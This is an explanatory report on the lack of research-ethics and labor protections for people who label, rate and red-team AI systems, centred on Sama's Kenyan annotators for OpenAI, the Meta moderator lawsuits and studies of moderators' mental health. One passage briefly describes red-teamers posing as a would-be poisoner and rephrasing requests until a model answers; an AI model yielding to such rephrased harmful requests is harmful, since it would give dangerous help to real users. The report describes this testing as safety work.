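# Human subjects protections for people who give feedback to AI systems

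## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and what could protect them?

AI systems such as chatbots depend on people's judgments. Annotators compare a model's answers and mark the better one, or sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Ordinary users press a thumbs-down button under an answer they dislike. Here, "feedback giver" means anyone whose labels, ratings, attacks or conversations a developer uses to train or test an AI system.

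Much of this work is dull and harmless, but not all of it. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, the Kenyan annotator Ephantus Kanyugi describes spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, zooming in on wounds to outline them. Two bodies of rules might protect people who do this work: research ethics, which protects people whom scientists study, and labor law, which protects people who work for an employer. People who give feedback to AI systems somewhat resemble both groups, but they may fall outside both sets of protections.

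### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

A language model that has only been trained on text from the internet makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model answered George W. Bush and then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 gave the name and the dates in office and stopped. One of the methods behind that change is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer.

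*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of how this works. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that supplies annotators' work to AI developers). The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then compared answers the model had produced.

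Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach. The annotator sees two answers, A and B, and prefers A. (In practice OpenAI showed between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs for one sitting's work.) Her choice does not go straight into the chatbot. It goes into the training data of a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

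−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to about 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards her choice. Using comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a model that could predict its annotators' preferences on answers that none of them had seen.

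In the last step, the chatbot writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting version so that it doesn't produce odd text that happens to score well. People label nothing at this stage, but the annotator's choice about the bear still shapes the model, even though she may have left the project weeks ago.

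The gains were large enough that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly the preferences of their own labelers and researchers. Even in that small group, any two annotators agreed only about 73% of the time.

Models have taken over part of the work of giving feedback, but people still do a good deal of it. According to Lambert, models now write most example answers better than people can at scale, and academic studies find that preference data from models works about as well as data from people. The leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though nobody outside them knows what mix of human and model data they use. People also write difficult prompts and establish the correct answers for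 tests.

### The other roles

RLHF annotators encounter harmful material incidentally. For instance, OpenAI's contractors had to mark whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, or encouraged self-harm or terrorism. Other annotators read almost only harmful material, because developers need many human-labeled examples to train classifiers that screen out content such as violent text automatically. In the best-known case, Kenyan workers at the data vendor Sama labeled disturbing text for ChatGPT's safety systems.

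Content moderators, who review users' posts for a platform, do work very similar to annotators'. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderators' decisions also become data for training automatic detection systems. The two jobs therefore overlap, which matters because researchers know far more about moderators' mental health than about annotators'.

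A red-teamer has to write harmful requests as well as read the responses. She might pose as someone who wants to poison a relative, and keep rephrasing the request until the model answers it or she runs out of ideas. Some red-teamers are staff or volunteers, but data annotation firms also sell red-teaming to AI developers, along with RLHF, according to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025).

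Another group is interactive participants, people whose live exchanges with a model supply the data. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which a paid annotator talked with the model and chose between two possible replies. When annotators choose at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the reply they preferred. Annotators also supply their own half of the conversation, which may include things about themselves.

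Ordinary users also give feedback, but without pay. They can rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or down, or pick the better of two answers, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user picks. Some developers train on these choices, while others use them only to measure how well a model is doing. Developers also use people's prompts. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on an OpenAI test page. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that their data could be used for training, and it filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Probably few of those customers thought they were taking part in research.

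### The chain from developer to worker

A developer who needs paid feedback usually buys it from a vendor. According to Lambert, the two sign a contract, agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases, and then exchange data in weekly batches. A small contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The developer wants comparisons between its current model's answers because comparisons between an older model's answers are less useful. This probably helps explain why the work comes in bursts.

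The vendor that finds the workers is either an outsourcing firm or a platform. Outsourcing firms run offices with human managers, like call centers. Platforms use software to manage freelancers who work at home and to assign their tasks. Pidoux and colleagues counted 17 large outsourcing firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. These firms mostly serve clients in North America and Europe and hire on short-term contracts. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that companies and call centers recruit some data workers across the Global South, but most find tasks on global platforms as independent "work providers".

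*The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from data workers' labor without taking responsibility for managing them, supervising them or setting their wages. Few data workers have formal employee status. Developers also outsource this work within rich countries. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that they worked through similar networks of contractors.

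Nobody has a proper count of the people who give feedback to AI systems. The figure in the news in late 2026 is more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) repeats this figure from a Reuters story and also reports that Meta owns 49% of Scale AI.

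Outlier advertises over 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries and over $600 million in payments. That averages roughly $670 per person over the life of the platform, so it seems unlikely that all of them have regular work. Outlier's general manager told Fast Company Middle East that the platform had paid tens of thousands of people over about a year. The 900,000 figure is probably closer to a count of everyone who has passed the entry checks.

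Oxford Economics estimates that the industry provided earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people in the United States alone in 2024, after adjusting for those who work on several platforms. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are* (2025) notes that Scale AI commissioned the study and supplied data for it, so the source is hardly neutral. AFP puts the number worldwide in the millions. Several hundred thousand seems a safe minimum, and the true figure could be several times higher. Unpaid users who rate answers would add to that.

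### Two systems of protection

Modern research ethics in the United States owes much to the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the untreated disease would do to them. The researchers misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 sets out three principles.

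Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide get extra protection. In practice, this requires informed consent, which is voluntary agreement from someone who understands the task, its risks and its uses, and who can withdraw.

Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and making sure that the benefits justify the remaining risks. This can be hard to ensure for people who give feedback, because their work may go unused. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on human data that never reaches a final model. An annotator who spent a week reading violent text for such data may have been harmed with very little benefit to justify it.

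Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. Researchers should not pick subjects because they are poor, close at hand or easy to pressure, as the men in Tuskegee were. Data work raises a similar concern when workers in Nairobi read abuse so that users elsewhere do not have to. The parallel is limited, because annotators know they are working, they are paid, and many of them want the jobs. Pidoux and colleagues, several of whom are former moderators or annotators, stress that data workers object to their working conditions, not to the work itself.

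The Common Rule, a US regulation, turns these principles into duties. Before a study starts, an institutional review board (IRB) examines its risks and consent procedure.

Labor law addresses a different problem, the weak bargaining position of a single worker facing an employer. It sets minimum pay, requires a reasonably safe workplace, provides for injured workers, and protects the right to organize. It does little to ensure that workers understand beforehand how unpleasant the job will be.

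The table compares what a worker in the United States who spends two months rating violent text could expect as a subject in a study under the Common Rule and as an employee. It gives the general rules and leaves out the exceptions.

| | As a research subject | As an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Prior risk review | An IRB weighs risks against benefits before the study starts | No outside approval in advance; the employer must keep the workplace free of serious known hazards |
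| Consent | Researchers must explain the task and its risks, and she must agree freely | Taking the job counts as agreement |
| Withdrawal | She can stop at any time without penalty | She can quit, but refusing a task may cost her the job |
| Minimum wage | None; the IRB checks that payment does not pressure people into taking part | Yes |
| Injury compensation | No general right; for riskier studies, researchers must tell her whether any is available | Workers' compensation, though cover for purely mental injury varies by state |
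| Right to organize | None | Yes |

A worker would be best off with both research and labor protections. Research protections help her mostly before she sees the first text, while labor protections matter more afterwards, when she wants her wages or needs a therapist. An IRB may object that a payment is so high that it clouds people's judgment, whereas a labor inspector objects when it is too low.

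A person who gives feedback to an AI system may well have neither research protections nor labor protections. The Common Rule mainly covers federally funded research, and a private developer that buys labels from a vendor can often stay outside it. Even at a university, the person may count as someone who helps to make a dataset and not as a "human subject" in the legal sense. The main US labor protections cover employees, but a freelancer on a platform is usually an independent contractor, at least on paper. Workers outside the US depend on local rules. AFP notes that Kenya has no law on data annotation work, and many other countries don't either.

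In lawsuits in the United States, workers accuse Scale AI of failing to pay them, wrongly treating them as contractors, and exposing them to traumatic content without adequate safeguards. Some allege that they had to talk with a chatbot about topics such as how to poison a person. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases, but it told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics in advance, lets them stop a task whenever they choose, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline.

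Taken at face value, that reply describes something close to consent and withdrawal. But the company decides what the warning contains, and no independent board reviews the task first. Stopping can also cost workers income. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's rules on screen monitoring, under which a freelancer can refuse to be monitored but then cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it.

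Workers could try to bargain together for better terms, and the Communications Workers of America study calls on AI companies and their contractors to respect workers' right to do so. US federal labor law does not give that right to workers who really are independent contractors.

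## What happened to the workers in Kenya?

The annotators in the best-documented case so far were employees of Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, rather than freelancers. Sama paid them monthly salaries and offered them counseling. It marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The case suggests that a salaried job at a company with good intentions is not enough to protect people who label disturbing text.

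### Labeling text for ChatGPT's filter

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from internet text that contained plenty of them. OpenAI built a classifier to filter out such text, and starting in November 2021, the company sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail.

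Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had worked on the filter and that it ended up in ChatGPT, but the working conditions are disputed.

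The two companies signed three contracts in late 2021, together worth about $200,000. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so a person on the sexual abuse team probably read little else all week. One man said he had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally.

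The workers and Sama disagree about how much the workers had to read. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Nobody could read 250 long passages in a shift, so anyone who met the higher target must have had mostly short ones or skimmed. Even by Sama's figure, workers had to read 70 passages about abuse, hatred or violence in a shift.

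Workers could not always have labeled a text correctly by skimming it. In March 2022, one worker had to label a story that began with an unmistakable rape but later described the victim as taking part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document containing her question includes no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The evidence on pay is better, because Perrigo saw payslips. Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Senior workers who checked the agents' labels could take home up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. At the bottom, then, the two accounts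 differ by only 14 cents an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. (The comparison is rough, since minimum wages normally apply before tax.)

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of this work, and the lowest-paid agents received about 11% of that. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders. Sama has a point, since no outsourcing firm can pass on its whole fee, but the sums were tiny for a company like OpenAI. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so an extra $2 an hour, enough to roughly double an agent's pay, would have cost $32,000.

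The workers and Sama also disagreed about counseling. All four interviewees said that sessions were unhelpful, and rare because the pressure to be productive left little time for them. Two said that they could attend only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said that the claim about group sessions was incorrect and that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in a group. Both sides may be describing the same program, since workers can be entitled to counseling but have too much work to use it.

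OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counseling, that they could refuse any task without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. An ethics board would probably have asked for similar protections, but it would also have asked for evidence of them before workers received the first passage. OpenAI did not claim to have checked that the protections were in place.

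### Why the work stopped

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images and charged $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document Perrigo reviewed, some of the images fell into OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work had begun, and that it ended the pilot immediately and dismissed staff who had not vetted the request properly. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, so it could not confirm what they showed.

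Sama then canceled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labeling, and gave the image request as its reason. Four employees said their managers instead blamed Perrigo's earlier investigation into Sama's moderators for Facebook, which TIME had published on February 14. Three days after it was published, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations could easily be true, since a company already being criticized over one disturbing contract had good reason to drop another that had just gone wrong.

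Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Most of the annotators moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up almost 30% of an agent's monthly pay before commission. Others lost their jobs. The human resources team told the workers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, and they answered that labeling it was how they supported their families. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with 50% unemployment. Canceling the work ended the exposure, but it left the workers with less money and did nothing for those who were already unwell.

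### Two contracts that people mix up

Sama's content moderation for Facebook was a separate and much bigger operation. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, writes that Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. One moderator in the article had taught science to university students before taking the job.

| | Text labeling for OpenAI | Content moderation for Meta |
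|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2021 to March 2022 | 2019 to early 2023 |
| Workers | About three dozen | About 200 jobs at the end |
| Material | Written passages | Facebook posts, including images and videos |
| Purpose | Examples to train a filter | Decisions on what to remove from the platform |
| Contract value | About $200,000, not paid in full | $3.9 million |
| Lowest hourly pay | $1.32 (TIME) or $1.46 (Sama) | About $1.50 (TIME) |

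People easily confuse Sama's Facebook moderators with its OpenAI annotators because both groups worked in the same city, at about the same time and for similar wages. The same reporter exposed both, as the Columbia Journalism Review notes. Quartz, in an article based on TIME's investigation, wrote that the work for OpenAI involved hours of watching harmful videos, although the contracts were for text. In January 2023, Sama decided to give up all content moderation and language work, which ended the Facebook contract and led to about 200 redundancies. The copy of the Quartz article in the AI Incident Database instead attributes those redundancies to the completion of OpenAI's project. Moderators for Facebook and TikTok and annotators for ChatGPT have also made the distinction less clear by campaigning together, because they have similar complaints.

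The Facebook moderators filed the Kenyan lawsuits. If they win, the people who labeled text for ChatGPT won't receive any money, but they will have a useful precedent.

### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. He tried to unionize his colleagues, and Sama dismissed him. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, alleging forced labor, human trafficking, union-busting and a lack of psychological support. The trafficking claim concerns recruitment. Moderators from across Africa said they learned what the job involved only after signing contracts and moving to Nairobi. Sama denied wrongdoing and said its hiring was transparent. Meta's general position is that it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support.

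Meta first argued in court that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya and had never employed Motaung. In February 2023 the labor court refused to remove Meta from the case, and Meta appealed.

By then a second dispute had begun. Sama was making its moderators redundant, and Meta was moving the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel. In March 2023 moderators sued all three companies, and the group grew to about 185 people. They alleged that the redundancies were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to consider anyone who had worked for Sama. They also complained of low pay and poor mental health care, and psychiatric assessments of many of them later became part of the case. They asked for $1.6 billion, about $8.6 million per person and roughly 400 times the value of Sama's $3.9 million contract. The claim only makes sense with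 Meta as a defendant, because Sama could never have paid that much.

In June 2023 the labor court issued temporary orders requiring the companies to keep the moderators in their jobs until it decided the case, and to provide proper medical and psychiatric care. The judge took the preliminary view that Meta was the moderators' real employer and Sama only its agent, because Meta owned the work, supplied the digital system they used, set their performance standards, and paid them through Sama.

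In an interim ruling like this, the judge decides only whether a claim has enough substance to justify protecting the claimants until trial. A trial judge who has heard all the evidence may reach a different conclusion. In August 2023 the court sent the parties to mediation. The talks collapsed in October, and the dispute went back to the judges. The moderators' side accused Meta of stalling.

On September 20, 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled on both cases together, dismissing Meta's appeals and holding that moderators could sue the company in Kenya. This is the Kenyan courts' most important decision so far, but it did not establish that Meta employed the moderators, that anyone trafficked or mistreated them, that the redundancies broke the law, or that Meta owes them anything.

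### Is the client responsible?

Whether Meta is liable will probably depend on how much control it had over the moderators. They applied Meta's rules, in Meta's software, to posts on Meta's platform. But Sama recruited them, signed their contracts, ran their wellness program and dismissed them. A client can also object that a test based on control is too broad. A bank that outsources its call center supplies the scripts and software and sets targets for call times, yet few people would say that the bank employs the call center's staff. If Kenyan courts adopt a broad version of the test, many foreign companies will become the employers of workers in Kenya whom they did not hire.

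That worry is legitimate, but the moderators have a better case than most call center staff would, because Meta decided what violent material the moderators had to judge and how the system presented it. Those decisions affect the risk of psychological harm as much as anything Sama did in its office.

OpenAI's annotators would find it harder to argue that OpenAI was their employer. OpenAI chose the passages, and questions about difficult labels went to its researchers. But by its own account it set no productivity targets, the project lasted only a few months, and Sama managed the teams. A court could reasonably treat Meta as an employer and OpenAI as an ordinary customer.

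More moderators have sued while the earlier cases are pending. In August 2026, Muthoni covered a new suit in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One claimant, identified only as MAE, accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ, of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. No court has ruled on these allegations. The claimants want Sh120 million each, or a little over $900,000, about a ninth of what the 2023 group wants per person. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for exploitative conditions.

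### The end of Sama

Sama kept Meta as a major client after leaving content moderation in 2023. The company said at the time that it would concentrate on computer vision, which means labeling images and video so that software can recognize what is in them. On April 16, 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That is more than five times the number of jobs lost with the Facebook moderation contract.

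Sama said that Meta had ended a major contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, added that client programs routinely change in outsourcing. These statements explain the redundancies but not why Meta ended the contract. Sama gave the redundancy notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles workers to a month's notice and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. A worker with two years at Sama was therefore guaranteed about a month's pay in severance.

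Sama, then called Samasource, said that its workers' incomes quadrupled after four years and that it wanted them to move on to other jobs within two. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) questions whether that happened. (The IFC, or International Finance Corporation, is the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies.) For the 1,108 people who lost their jobs in April to quadruple their incomes, they would all have had to find better work elsewhere at the same time and in the same city.

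On November 9, 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. In a letter to its creditors, the company blamed lawsuits. The lawsuits must have led to large legal fees and hurt Sama's reputation, but the loss seven months earlier of a contract that had supported more than a thousand jobs looks like at least as good an explanation. Sama also had an obvious interest in blaming the people who sued it.

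For those people, the liquidation makes it even more important whether the courts hold Meta liable. A liquidator sells what a company owns and pays its creditors in a fixed order. Kenyan law gives some unpaid wages priority, up to a limit. Damages for psychological injury generally rank with ordinary debts, behind secured lenders, and a worker whose case has not reached judgment must first prove that the company owes her anything. If she eventually wins Sh120 million and ordinary creditors recover 10% of what they are owed, she gets Sh12 million from Sama. She can collect the other Sh108 million from Meta if the court has also held Meta liable for the full amount, but she loses it if only Sama is liable.

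Much depends on what happens to Samasource Kenya EPZ in the liquidation, since the moderators are suing that subsidiary as well as its American parent. The former OpenAI annotators are in an even weaker position because they have no ruling that keeps OpenAI in a Kenyan court, and the company that OpenAI named as responsible for their pay and mental health care is shutting down.

The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization that works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, made a similar complaint that month. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that outsourcing leaves workers seeking redress from a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays out of reach. The group wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The title of its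 statement refers to Meta's "unlawful behaviour", which is the group's judgment, not a court's.

Compensation would have to come from a judgment or a settlement, and the only known attempt at a settlement failed in 2023. Regulation could help people who haven't yet been hurt. Kenya could, for example, make clients share liability for injuries to a contractor's workers, or require contractors to insure against such claims before taking on disturbing material. Many Kenyans would still benefit. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a workforce that still does poorly paid AI training and moderation, and now has its own organization, the Data Labelers Association.

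## What does harmful content do to the people who label it?

The accounts of the four Kenyan annotators who spoke to Perrigo can't show how common psychological harm is. Researchers have hardly studied annotators, so most of the numbers below come from studies of content moderators.

Content moderators and annotators do similar work, but at different speeds. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, write that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to judge an item and may judge thousands in a shift, including plenty of harmless spam. Annotators, including those at Sama, tend to see fewer items and spend longer on each. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, argue that annotation is more harmful because an annotator who has to apply several labels must read everything carefully. That is plausible,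 but they have no data comparing the two groups, and moderators see far more material, some of it video of real events.

### How common is distress among moderators?

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports one of the first large surveys of moderators. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. The main questionnaire, the CORE-10, has ten items on problems such as anxiety, depression and trauma over the past week. Each item scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 10 or less counts as non-clinical. Of the 188 moderators who completed it, 53% scored in the clinical range, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 6.9% were in the healthy range. The survey had no comparison group.

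In this survey, 34.6% of the moderators, about 65 people, had moderate to severe distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives the figure as 93.1%, or about 175 people. That is the percentage left after subtracting the healthy 6.9%, so it includes everyone with low or mild distress, many of whom were below the clinical cut-off.

Even 34.6% may be too high for moderators in general, because people whose work has traumatized them have more reason to fill in a survey about it. Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Of those who responded, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and another 24.4% were in the healthy range. The rate of moderate to severe distress for the whole company would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so who did not respond had it, and about 40% if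 they all did. An open online survey can't provide even this wide a range.

The lower rate could also reflect an easier job. These moderators were younger than those in the first survey and had spent less than two years in the role on average, compared with more than four. When asked how often they saw distressing content, their most common answer was less than once a month. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support, about half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

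In both surveys, people who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than people who rarely saw it. The gap at the single company was nearly 5 points on the 40-point scale. But in the earlier survey, the link was no longer statistically significant once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues conclude that a good workplace protects people. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if heavy exposure made people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about taking breaks. In that case, the analysis would wrongly attribute to isolation and guilt some harm that began with the content.

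### Symptoms and diagnoses

Questionnaires count symptoms but do not diagnose illness. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) used both questionnaires and clinical interviews, and the two methods produced strikingly different results.

Researchers first gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories and avoiding reminders of the trauma. For depression, 48.5% scored above the cut-off.

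Gauthier and colleagues then compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and technology support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. On the questionnaire, 5 of the 19 moderators (26%) seemed to have PTSD. Trained clinical interviewers assessed everyone and found PTSD in only one moderator (5%) and nobody in the comparison group. Estimates of PTSD in the general population over a year range from 0.2% to 8.4%, so 5% isn't clearly higher than normal. With only 19 moderators, though, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about a quarter.

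The interviews still gave some cause for concern. The moderators had more PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, mostly below the level of a diagnosis, and this was still true three months later. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times more likely to have one, but that ratio is based on those three people. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 people in the comparison group.

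The comparison group also showed signs of poor health. About 31% scored above the cut-off for depression, and 38.5% drank at hazardous levels, compared with 10.5% of the moderators. Some of these people labeled data for a living, so labeling may be associated with poor mental health even when the material is harmless. But the group also included customer service staff, whose jobs are frustrating too, and Gauthier and colleagues collected some of the data during the pandemic.

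### The Kenyan assessments

The highest figures come from Nairobi, where former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and Sama. In December 2024, they filed psychiatric assessments with the court. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the roughly 185 claimants.

These assessments have some advantages over the surveys. A psychiatrist made them, and may have to defend them under cross-examination. Nor do they cover just a handful of the worst cases. Even if every claimant without a diagnosis was perfectly well, three quarters of the group had PTSD, and the group is almost as large as the number of moderation jobs that Sama cut in 2023. (More people than that had passed through those jobs since 2019, so the claimants are not the whole workforce.)

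The claimants' side produced the assessments for a lawsuit, and the claimants knew that a diagnosis would help their case, which can lead people to exaggerate without meaning to. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job or compared them with a similar group, such as Nairobi call center staff who had also lost their jobs. By 2024 the moderators had other reasons to be unwell, including redundancy and a long legal fight, and many were far from home. The assessments are decent evidence that these people were ill, but much weaker evidence of how much of the illness came from the content, and they don't show how common such illness is among moderators elsewhere.

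The Nairobi and Seattle results could both be roughly right. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and they spent under five hours a day on disturbing material. Sama's moderators earned about $1.50 an hour. If working conditions matter as much as Spence and colleagues think, we would expect a very large gap between the two groups, though probably not as large as 5% against 75%.

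### What is known about annotators

Al Emadi and Zaghouani planned to survey and interview people who label hate speech. They ran out of time to get ethics approval, so they reviewed existing literature instead, most of it about moderators. They conclude that prolonged exposure harms annotators, but they have no testimony or measurements from annotators to support this.

For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Some first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. This group called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5% in the control group. Developers may well want labels like these, because they draw on personal experience. But the method works by having annotators relate the material more closely to themselves, and Munir and colleagues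 do not report whether it upset anyone.

Making harmful text seem less severe may not make readers feel better. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read softened versions of hateful comments rated them as less severe but were in no better a mood afterward.

The other evidence is mainly journalism. The Guardian's *In the end, you feel blank* (2026) describes women in India who watch hours of abusive content to train AI. One of them, Murmu, works on her veranda because it is one of the few places with a mobile signal, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*. She classifies pornographic material that software has flagged. The Guardian asked eight Indian annotation and moderation companies about psychological support, and only two said they provided any. In the United States, workers who trained xAI's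 chatbot Grok told Business Insider in 2025 that they had come across sexual material, including users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

The surveys contain evidence that some moderators escape psychological harm. Nearly a quarter of those at the company Spence and DeMarco studied were in the healthy range, and 18 of the 19 in Seattle did not have PTSD. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads a research project on AI workers, told The Guardian that some moderators may escape harm but that she had yet to see evidence of it. A better reason for her doubt is that harm may come late. The Guardian reports that researchers see a pattern of emotional numbing followed by delayed effects, and a survey of current workers would miss any effects that begin after they leave.

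### How reading or watching could cause harm

The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* lists secondary traumatic stress, vicarious trauma, burnout and compassion fatigue as conditions that researchers link to indirect exposure to trauma. They overlap a good deal. Secondary traumatic stress looks like PTSD, with intrusive thoughts and a constant feeling of being on edge. Vicarious trauma adds a change in how people see themselves and the world. For example, one item on Spence and colleagues' trauma scale is the statement that most people are not trustworthy. Someone who spends every working day reading about abuse sees a very skewed sample of human behavior, so it would not be surprising if her beliefs shifted.

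Gauthier and colleagues explain the fear symptoms as social learning. People learn what is dangerous partly by watching what happens to others. Someone who sees a serious crash on television may sensibly avoid that intersection afterwards. A moderator watches hundreds of terrible things happen to strangers and can't usefully avoid any of them, but the same learning may still take place.

People who label harmful content often remember it later without meaning to. The moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of work over two weeks. Distress over the worst memory predicted PTSD symptoms better than the number of memories did.

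Numbing is harder to interpret. It may help workers get through a shift, or it may be an early symptom of something worse. It also makes harm hard to measure, because a numb worker may report little distress.

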